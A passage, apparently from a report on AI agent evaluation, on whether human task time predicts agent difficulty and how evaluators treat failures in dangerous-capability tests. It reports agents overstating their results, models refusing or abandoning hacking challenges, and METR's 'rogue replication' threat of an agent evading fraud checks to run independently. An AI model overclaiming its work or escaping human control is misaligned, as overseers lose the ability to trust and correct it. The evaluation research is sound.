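- Items: people and agents fail on the same individual tasks.

One claim can hold without the others. For example, an agent might do worse on two-hour desktop tasks than on one-hour ones, which fits the ranking claim. If it also fails most five-minute desktop tasks, despite a time horizon of several hours in programming, the scale claim is false.

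### Estimating human time from agents' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, looked for a way to estimate how long tasks take people without paying anyone to attempt them. They collected pass-or-fail results for a large pool of models on five benchmarks and fitted a formula from item response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian also used:

P = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here P is a model's chance of completing a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's horizon formula. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how quickly the chance changes around that point. It was 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty would therefore succeed 98% of the time on a METR task and 75% on a GDPval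 task.

This first step uses no human data. In the second step, Liu and colleagues took METR's 170 tasks, for which they had human times, and fitted a straight line between each task's difficulty for models and the logarithm of its human time. The line had an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times the human time, so if one task takes people ten minutes, a task that is two units harder for models should take them about 51 minutes. The line can be used to estimate the human time for a new task from models' results on it.

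The R² is close to the 0.83 that Kwa and colleagues found, which isn't surprising because both analyses use METR's tasks and human times. It leaves 19% of the variation in the logarithm of human time unexplained. Because task times vary so widely, the estimate for a single task can still be far off. If task times typically differ from the average by a factor of 20, the estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.7. A task estimated at one hour could then easily take people 16 minutes or nearly four hours.

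The fit was weaker on *Cybench*, where human time is the first solve time in a contest. R² fell to 0.45, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained, although 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the actual time. Both figures can be true if most challenges took similar times, because an estimate can then be close without ranking the challenges correctly. Some of the scatter probably comes from the human times, since each first solve time depends on a single team.

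Liu and colleagues also left out every *Cybench* challenge that no model had solved, because the formula can't reliably rate a task from failures alone. This would have excluded any challenge that was quick for people but impossible for the models.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the alignment it uses, so its estimates can't be evidence for that alignment. Liu and colleagues justify the straight line partly by METR's trend. They reason that if models' ability and the logarithm of their horizon both rise steadily over time, the two should rise in proportion. They then fit the line to METR's tasks and apply it to other kinds of work, often where nobody has precisely timed people.

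The method also cannot represent a task that is easy for people and hard for agents. When the strongest models usually fail a task, the formula gives a human time longer than their horizon, which was about two hours in this study. It would therefore estimate more than two hours for the newest CAPTCHAs, which take people half a minute.

The growth rate is more convincing than the estimates for single tasks. Liu and colleagues used several benchmarks and found that horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's original figure of seven. This suggests that the growth isn't specific to METR's tasks. However, converting the results into hours still depends on METR's human times and on a straight line that doesn't account for the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found.

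### Commands and seconds at the terminal

Human time predicted agents' results less well in *TerminalWorld*, which is built from recordings of terminal sessions that developers had shared online. Its researchers ran eight models on 200 manually checked tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 62.5%, and the average was 54.8%. They then grouped the tasks by the length of the recording and by the number of commands in a cleaned-up version of the person's solution:

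| Commands in the solution | Length of the recording | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Over 180 seconds | 51.0% |
| 6 to 10 | Band with the highest pass rate | 70.6% |
| 21 or more | Under 60 seconds | 25.0% |
| 21 or more | Band with the highest pass rate | 41.2% |

The researchers conclude that the number of commands predicts failure better than recorded time does. Tasks with 21 or more commands were hard for agents however long the recording lasted. Recorded time also includes waiting, which an agent can do as well as a person. For example, compiling a large program might take several minutes but only one command.

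However, tasks with few commands weren't always easy. Those with one to five commands and long recordings had a slightly lower pass rate than the average task. Some of the groups are probably small, since there were only 200 tasks to divide among them.

The recordings are mostly planned demonstrations, whereas METR timed people who were seeing the task for the first time, so the recordings' lengths aren't comparable to METR's human times. Someone who gets through 21 commands in under a minute spends less than three seconds on each, which leaves no time to work anything out. The comparison is good evidence that the length of a demonstration is a poor guide to how hard a task is for agents, but much weaker evidence that the length of a first attempt is.

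A demonstration leaves out the search for the right tool, which is where many agents got stuck. In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the person's solution. One task called for a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. The agent spent 56 rounds trying to build the file's binary structure by hand. Two programs for making such files were already installed, and somebody who knew them would have needed only a few commands.

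Counting commands is a rough way to measure how much an agent has to get right in sequence. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) used more detailed measures of task structure on 45,769 programming tasks that one agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted several times each. Features of the correct fix, the code repository and the request explained 41% of the variation in the agent's pass rate. The best predictors were how many lines the fix deleted, how many separate places it changed and how far apart those places were. The wording of the request added almost no predictive power.

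Evaluators can compute these measures without timing people, but only for problems that already have a known correct fix. The measures also describe a single agent, and another might navigate a large repository better.

### An hour of programming and an hour on a desktop

METR's comparison of different kinds of work is the most direct test of the scale claim. In July 2025, METR estimated that the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on programming, mathematics contests and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. At that ratio, an agent with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on a desktop.

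The exact ratio is uncertain because METR lacked results for individual desktop tasks and assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its software tasks. The models are also old, and desktop horizons were growing about as fast as the others, so METR described desktop skills as about two years behind. But the gap would still be wide even if the estimate were far off. In its January 2026 note, METR also gives the example of a physical task, making coffee in the real world, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes.

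The ranking claim also held better for some kinds of work than others. Human time was strongly related to success on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard science questions, human time seemed to matter for GPT-4 Turbo but much less for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, few failures remain for human time to predict, and faulty questions may cause some of those.

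METR also warns against using substitutes for the time a task takes people. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and METR couldn't explain the result.

### Equal scores with different failures

Neither a ranking nor a scale shows whether people and agents fail on the same items. In this invented example, a person and two agents attempt the same ten tasks:

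| Tasks | Person | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| 5 and 6 | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 7 to 10 | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Total | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The person and both agents have the same score. The person's results predict agent A's perfectly, but they are wrong more often than right for agent B, which solved everything the person failed and failed most of what the person solved. An evaluator who concluded from the person's failures that tasks 7 to 10 were too hard for agents of this level would be wrong about B on all four.

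Cohen's kappa measures this kind of agreement. It is 1 when two sides always succeed and fail on the same tasks, and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here it is 1 for the person and agent A, and about −0.67 for the person and agent B.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA, a set of questions about 800 PDF documents, such as financial filings and government reports. People and an agent using Gemini 3 Pro searched the documents with the same search engine, and both answered about 82% of the test questions correctly. However, the kappa between them, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. People alone answered 54 questions correctly, and the agent alone answered 53.

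By these counts, both sides must have correctly answered the same 360 or so of the 500 test questions, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that the two succeed on largely different questions. Their failures overlapped much less. Each side failed somewhat fewer than 90 questions, and the other side answered about 60% of those correctly. Still, both failed on roughly 33 questions, about twice as many as chance would produce.

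People and the agent also went wrong at different steps. In 64% of the failures specific to people, they found the right page but misread it, for example by mistaking the person who signed a document for the one who approved it. Of the agent's own failures, 43% came from looking in the wrong document and 43% from misreading the right one. People answered about half of the questions correctly with their first search, compared with about 12% for the agent, which caught up by searching repeatedly.

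Some of the disagreement may come from ordinary human inconsistency. People answered 99.4% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave them the right pages, so most of their mistakes were probably lapses rather than a lack of ability. Two people might lapse on different questions. Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43, so a model's failures are easier to predict from another model's failures than from a person's.

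### Effort carries over better than success

*Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six experienced programmers with an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 84 tasks in 15 keyboard-controlled, text-based programs, such as file managers. The programmers completed 76.4% of the tasks on their first attempt, and the agent completed 82.9%.

Across the tasks, the rank correlation between people's success rates and the agent's was only 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.57). The agent had high success rates on five tasks where people had low ones, and the reverse was true of six others, so these differences largely cancelled out in the totals. The true correlation may be higher, because six people and three agent runs per task give only rough estimates of the success rates, and such noise tends to weaken a correlation.

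The amount of work each task took was more closely related between people and the agent. The agent tended to write more reasoning on tasks that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.62, and the number of keys people pressed had a correlation of 0.77 with the number the agent pressed. Part of the correlation in keys arises because both must type any long sentence a task requires. But it was still 0.48 when Hu and colleagues counted only the keys used to move around, delete and give commands.

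Tasks that took people more work usually took the agent more work too, even though the two worked in different ways. People used 42% of their key presses to move around the screen, while the agent used 14%. People also deleted far more than the agent did.

In the long desktop workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents' effort generally followed human time more closely than their success did. Human time may therefore be a better guide to the budget an agent needs than to whether it will finish. This also makes a fixed step limit risky for the tasks that take people longest.

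### Where human difficulty is a good guide

The best argument that difficulty measured on people carries over to agents is that some of the same things make tasks hard for both. A longer task usually has more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. Fixes scattered over many places were hard for the agent that Al-Haque and Johnson studied, and earlier research found that human programmers were more likely to introduce faults when their changes were scattered. If people and agents share these causes of difficulty, the time people take on a task can predict agents' success even when the two work in different ways.

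The time people take is a good enough measure to sort METR's software tasks into broad bands, such as minutes, hours and days. An evaluator with a new agent could start with tasks that take people about an hour, then move to longer or shorter ones depending on the results.

Difficulty measured on people is also good enough to track progress within one kind of work. METR notes that the trend changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

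### Where it misleads

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from tasks that are closer in difficulty. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six kinds of cognitive test. The kinds that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, but within each kind, the difficulty of individual questions for children only slightly matched their difficulty for models. Relative to children, models did better on fractions than on addition. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes.

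The link between human and model difficulty is similarly weak for exam questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions that real students had answered, including medical exam questions that had each been attempted by more than 300 students. More than 20 models predicted how hard each question was for students, and their predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty. Whether the models themselves answered a question correctly was even less informative about its difficulty for students, because many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models.

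*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of models on six sets of questions. Most human-based measures of difficulty correlated weakly or not at all with difficulty for the models, and some correlated negatively. But many of these measures were indirect, such as school grade or answer length, and a long answer isn't necessarily a hard one. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using human completion times or success rates to predict what models find difficult.

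All three studies tested models on questions rather than on the long series of actions an agent has to take. They may understate how well human difficulty carries over to agents, since longer tasks give people and agents more of the same opportunities to fail. They could also overstate it, because written questions don't include obstacles such as moving pop-ups or login pages.

Still, human difficulty is a poor basis for comparing tasks of similar length, and an evaluator would do better to look at how similar agents did on the same tasks. Nor can it reliably convert a horizon in programming into one for desktop work, which requires testing agents on the desktop.

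It is even riskier to assume that an agent that fails a five-minute task will also fail a five-hour one, because no single scale covers every kind of work. A programming agent may fail the five-minute task because it has trouble with one button, but still complete a five-hour task that requires no clicking.

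## What evaluators do when an agent stops at an easy step

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities to find out how much harm a model could do, or help a person do. Suppose an agent in one of these tests can't close a pop-up and so never reaches the hard part of a simulated attack. Recording a failure may understate the danger, because an attacker could give the agent a better tool or close the pop-up by hand. Removing the pop-up may overstate what the agent can do alone, since real websites have pop-ups too.

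### Which failures count depends on the threat

In the earlier ten-step example, the agent usually missed one easy click and finished the task about 25% of the time. If a person did the click, it would finish about 83% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different threats:

| Threat | Who could get past the click | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acting alone with its standard tools | Only the agent | 25% |
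| An agent acting alone after a developer has improved its tools | The developer, in advance | Up to about 82% |
| A person using an agent | The person, during the attack | 83% |

An easy step offers very little protection against the last of these threats. At about 31 seconds per CAPTCHA, one accomplice could clear more than 900 in an eight-hour day. Expert help is harder to find. In the campus hacking contest, the person doing the pair hacking knew about reverse engineering, and few would-be attackers do.

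When the threat is an agent acting alone, the obstacle may belong in the test. METR studies "rogue replication", in which an agent gets and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that such an agent might have to avoid fraud-prevention teams. A test without sign-up checks would be too easy to measure this threat. Such checks don't always stop an agent, though. Claude Mythos 5 let a CAPTCHA expire but still registered its account.

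OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks. That is reassuring about agents acting alone, but much less so about a skilled person who could join the pieces together. OpenAI rated the models High for cybersecurity, below its top level of Critical, and added safeguards.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that limits on an agent's budget raise the same question. A budget that cuts an agent off early distorts a measurement of its general ability to hack, but the limit is part of what the test measures if the claim is only about that agent with that budget.

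### Sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them

In a set of example guidelines, METR (2024) recommended measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work on its training and tools. Thieves could retrain a stolen model, and users of a public one will try prompts and tools that its evaluators never thought of. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, crashes, and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left.
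- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause problems elsewhere. An agent that checks every step and runs out of budget could check less, but would then make more mistakes on other tasks.

Evaluators should fix every spurious failure and leave the real ones uncorrected. They can also fix tradeoff failures, or try to fix the most important ones on practice tasks and then accept any failures that remain in the test.

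Whether a failure is spurious doesn't depend on how easy the step is for people. People can easily close a moving pop-up, but no simple instruction would make every agent fast enough to do it, so failing to close one probably isn't spurious. Refusing a task is spurious even if the task is very hard.

The guidelines also allow three ways to repair a failure. Evaluators can fix the cause and rerun the task, get the agent past the problem and let it continue, or count the run as a success. The last is by far the riskiest because it treats the agent as certain to complete the remaining steps. Suppose an agent stops at the second of ten steps. If it had a 98% chance of completing each of the remaining eight, it would have finished about 85% of the time, but with an 80% chance at each step, it would have finished only 17% of the time.

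METR warns that its approach can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. It also described the 2024 guidelines as informed guesses and hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation.

Evaluators have to identify the threat they are testing for before they decide which obstacles to remove. METR's list of task bugs that evaluators should always repair includes a service that blocks the agent as a bot. Repairing this is reasonable if the designers never intended the obstacle, as when a programming task needs a page from a site that blocks bots. But in a test of whether an agent can open accounts for itself, the block is part of the task.

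### Removing environment faults

The obvious remedy for an environment fault is to leave out the affected tasks, as METR did in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks out of 170. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others required actions the agent's set-up didn't allow.

Excluding those seven tasks raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faults had lowered both results without changing how the models compared. The change was small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which ranged from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

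The correction didn't change METR's view of the risk either. METR had forecast that OpenAI's models might reach a horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Adding 28% raises that to about 17 hours, and METR considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic threats it was assessing.

Broken tasks matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. METR also calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matched the best agent's result on each task. Removing the seven tasks raised that horizon from about 10 hours to 15 hours 35 minutes. METR says it doesn't publish horizons at 99% reliability partly because they are sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short of 99%.

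Kirgis and colleagues found a far larger effect in τ-Bench Airline, a test of airline customer-service agents. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks flawed: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The score was the share of tasks a model passed in all five attempts. Leaving out the flawed tasks raised the average for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged about 1.6% on those tasks.

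To find these tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for ones that almost every agent failed and ones on which stronger agents did relatively badly. The second pattern is especially useful because a better agent should rarely do worse on a fair task. Language models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

Both corrections are likely to raise scores. METR calls its procedure "highly biased" because it investigated only failed runs. Reading failed runs can't reveal false successes, where the grader accepted a wrong answer. Evaluators who remove unfair failures should read a sample of successes just as carefully.

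Leaving out a task also gives no information about whether the agent could have done it. If complicated tasks break more often, the remaining set will be easier than the original. Repairing the task and running it again takes longer but avoids both problems.

Some failures are only partly the environment's fault, as with the missing display in the campus contest. Leaving out that challenge would have hidden that the agent failed to change its approach.

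### Refusals and abandoned attempts

An agent can also score zero without seriously attempting the task. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs from nine unnamed models, each of which attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model did little except refuse. It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three other models started some challenges and then gave up, for example by claiming that the task was impossible or asking the user for help.

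UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the first model could solve the challenges it had refused. An attacker who found a way around the refusals might get much better results. Evaluators can at least report the range of possible success rates. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and refuses another 30%, its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

UK AISI found this by reading some of the logs, measuring their length and using a language model to search them for particular statements. The pass rates alone didn't reveal any of it. Searching 90 long logs for one statement cost about £30. UK AISI recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks alongside their scores.

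Government institutes have since developed the practice further. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators on how to build and test these searches. UK AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the log.

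### The same conditions for people and agents

A human baseline can help show whether the task, the set-up or the agent is at fault. In *OS-Omni*, published in November 2026, Shen and colleagues advise evaluators to start people and agents from the same state and score them with the same program. Evaluators should also record how long people take and where they find the instructions ambiguous. They should exclude crashes, service outages and grader errors from the comparison and report the share of invalid runs separately. The benchmark's main results table gives only success rates.

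Human failures are informative when the same scorer grades people and agents. People failed about 23% of the *OS-Omni* tasks, even though they had the basic software skills required. Their failures may show that a grader rejects good work, that an instruction is unclear, or that a step that looks easy, such as saving the file in the right format, isn't reliably easy for people.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a phone with a desktop. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall average, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people, but the gap varied enormously by platform:

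| Platform | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

People and agents can have different controls even when they share a starting state and scorer. Agents could send several lines of Python at once on the desktop systems and several commands at once on Android, but only one action per turn on iOS. People presumably operated the phone directly. The restriction may explain part of the gap between people and agents on iOS, but it can't explain the gap on macOS, where it didn't apply.

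Evaluators could investigate this by having people attempt the iOS tasks with the agent's own tools, choosing one action at a time from still screenshots. If people's success rate fell from 75% to nearly 40%, the interface would be a likely cause of the agents' trouble. If it barely changed, the agents would probably lack some skill that people have. A low human score would need careful interpretation, because people have little practice working this way. The experiment also wouldn't show how well the agent would do with better tools, which is what matters if an attacker could build them.

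### Looking for tasks that are harder than predicted

Reading every log is slow, so evaluators need a way to choose which to read first. Krsteski and Meyer (August 2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used results from 17 benchmarks to try to predict how hard a task would be for agents before any agent attempted it. One useful clue was how uncertain small language models were about each next word in written reasoning about the task.

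Once agents have attempted the task, evaluators can subtract the predicted difficulty from the observed difficulty to get a residual. A large positive residual means agents found the task harder than predicted, perhaps because it is impossible or the grader is wrong. A negative residual means they found it easier, perhaps because the solution was in their training data.

Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI had audited. Difficulty is measured here in standard deviations from the benchmark's average:

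| Problem found in the audit | Agents' success rate | Observed difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information in the instructions | 9.0% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| Signs that models had seen the solution | 71.8% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

Both residuals have the expected sign, but the examples are weak evidence for the method. The predicted difficulty was the same for both tasks, so ranking them by success rate alone would have given the same order. Krsteski and Meyer also chose cases where the audit had already found a problem.

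The predictions are rough. Their rank correlation with observed difficulty was about 0.40 when the method had learned from other tasks in the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark it hadn't seen. Many large residuals will therefore come from poor predictions rather than broken tasks.

Even an accurate prediction of agents' performance couldn't distinguish an impossible task from one that stops agents at an easy step. If the task description didn't mention a moving pop-up, agents would do worse than predicted, and the task would look broken even though people could complete it. Residuals, the differences between actual and predicted performance, are best used to decide which logs to read first. They also require full agent runs, so they can't identify a bad task until someone has paid for those runs.

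### Scoring the steps separately

Evaluators can also test the steps of an attack one at a time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* did this with a set of challenges that each had a single objective, such as mapping a network or avoiding detection. Another set tested whether the model could carry out a multi-stage attack from start to finish. The full attacks show whether the agent needs a person at all, and the single steps show which parts that person would have to supply.

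Evaluators can't predict the result of a full attack just by multiplying the scores from separate steps. In a full attack, the agent also has to decide what to do next and carry information from one step to another, and the separate tests may leave out both.

When step scores come from a full run, an early failure can affect the scores of later steps. *OSWORLD 2.0* would label the steps after a blockage Untested. An early mistake can also spoil work that the agent would otherwise have done correctly, so *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed runs, recorded only the first uncorrected failure in each, much as Barke and colleagues did.

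Evaluators can test the later steps by starting the agent partway through the task, for instance already logged in to a system. This removes the effect of earlier mistakes, but it can also give away part of the solution, because a working login reveals which system to attack and that it is possible to get in.

### Running the task again without the block

The most direct way to measure the effect of an obstacle is to run the task with and without it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) did this with 16 models, comparing each clean task with versions that added one or more hazards. Agents claimed more than they had achieved in 27.4% of clean runs and 39.8% of runs with an added fault. The fault therefore accounts for only about 12 percentage points, but an evaluator who saw only the runs with the fault might have blamed it for every false claim.

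Removing one obstacle at a time can miss problems caused by a combination of obstacles. In tasks with several hazards, 18.9% of the failures the researchers flagged didn't appear in any matching run with a single hazard. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since agents don't behave the same way every time.

A single successful rerun also proves little, because it could happen by chance. An agent that finishes a task 25% of the time would succeed on about one rerun in four even if evaluators changed nothing. Twenty runs of each version would be much more convincing. If the agent finished about 5 with the block in place and 17 without it, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

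When the evaluator can't remove an obstacle, a person can help at that step only. The helper should do as little as possible and record exactly what they did. Clicking a button for the agent reveals almost nothing about the solution, whereas telling it to stop running a program and read the code shows it where the answer is. Shen and colleagues also suggest putting numbered marks on a screenshot to find out whether an agent can't locate a button or can't plan the task.

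Evaluators can report success rates with and without help, along with the time and expertise the help required. In the RAND study, researchers only had to deal with hung processes, which almost any attacker could do. When the help is that simple, developers should base their safeguards against misuse on the higher rate. The lower rate applies only to an agent acting alone, and only until someone builds the tool it was missing.
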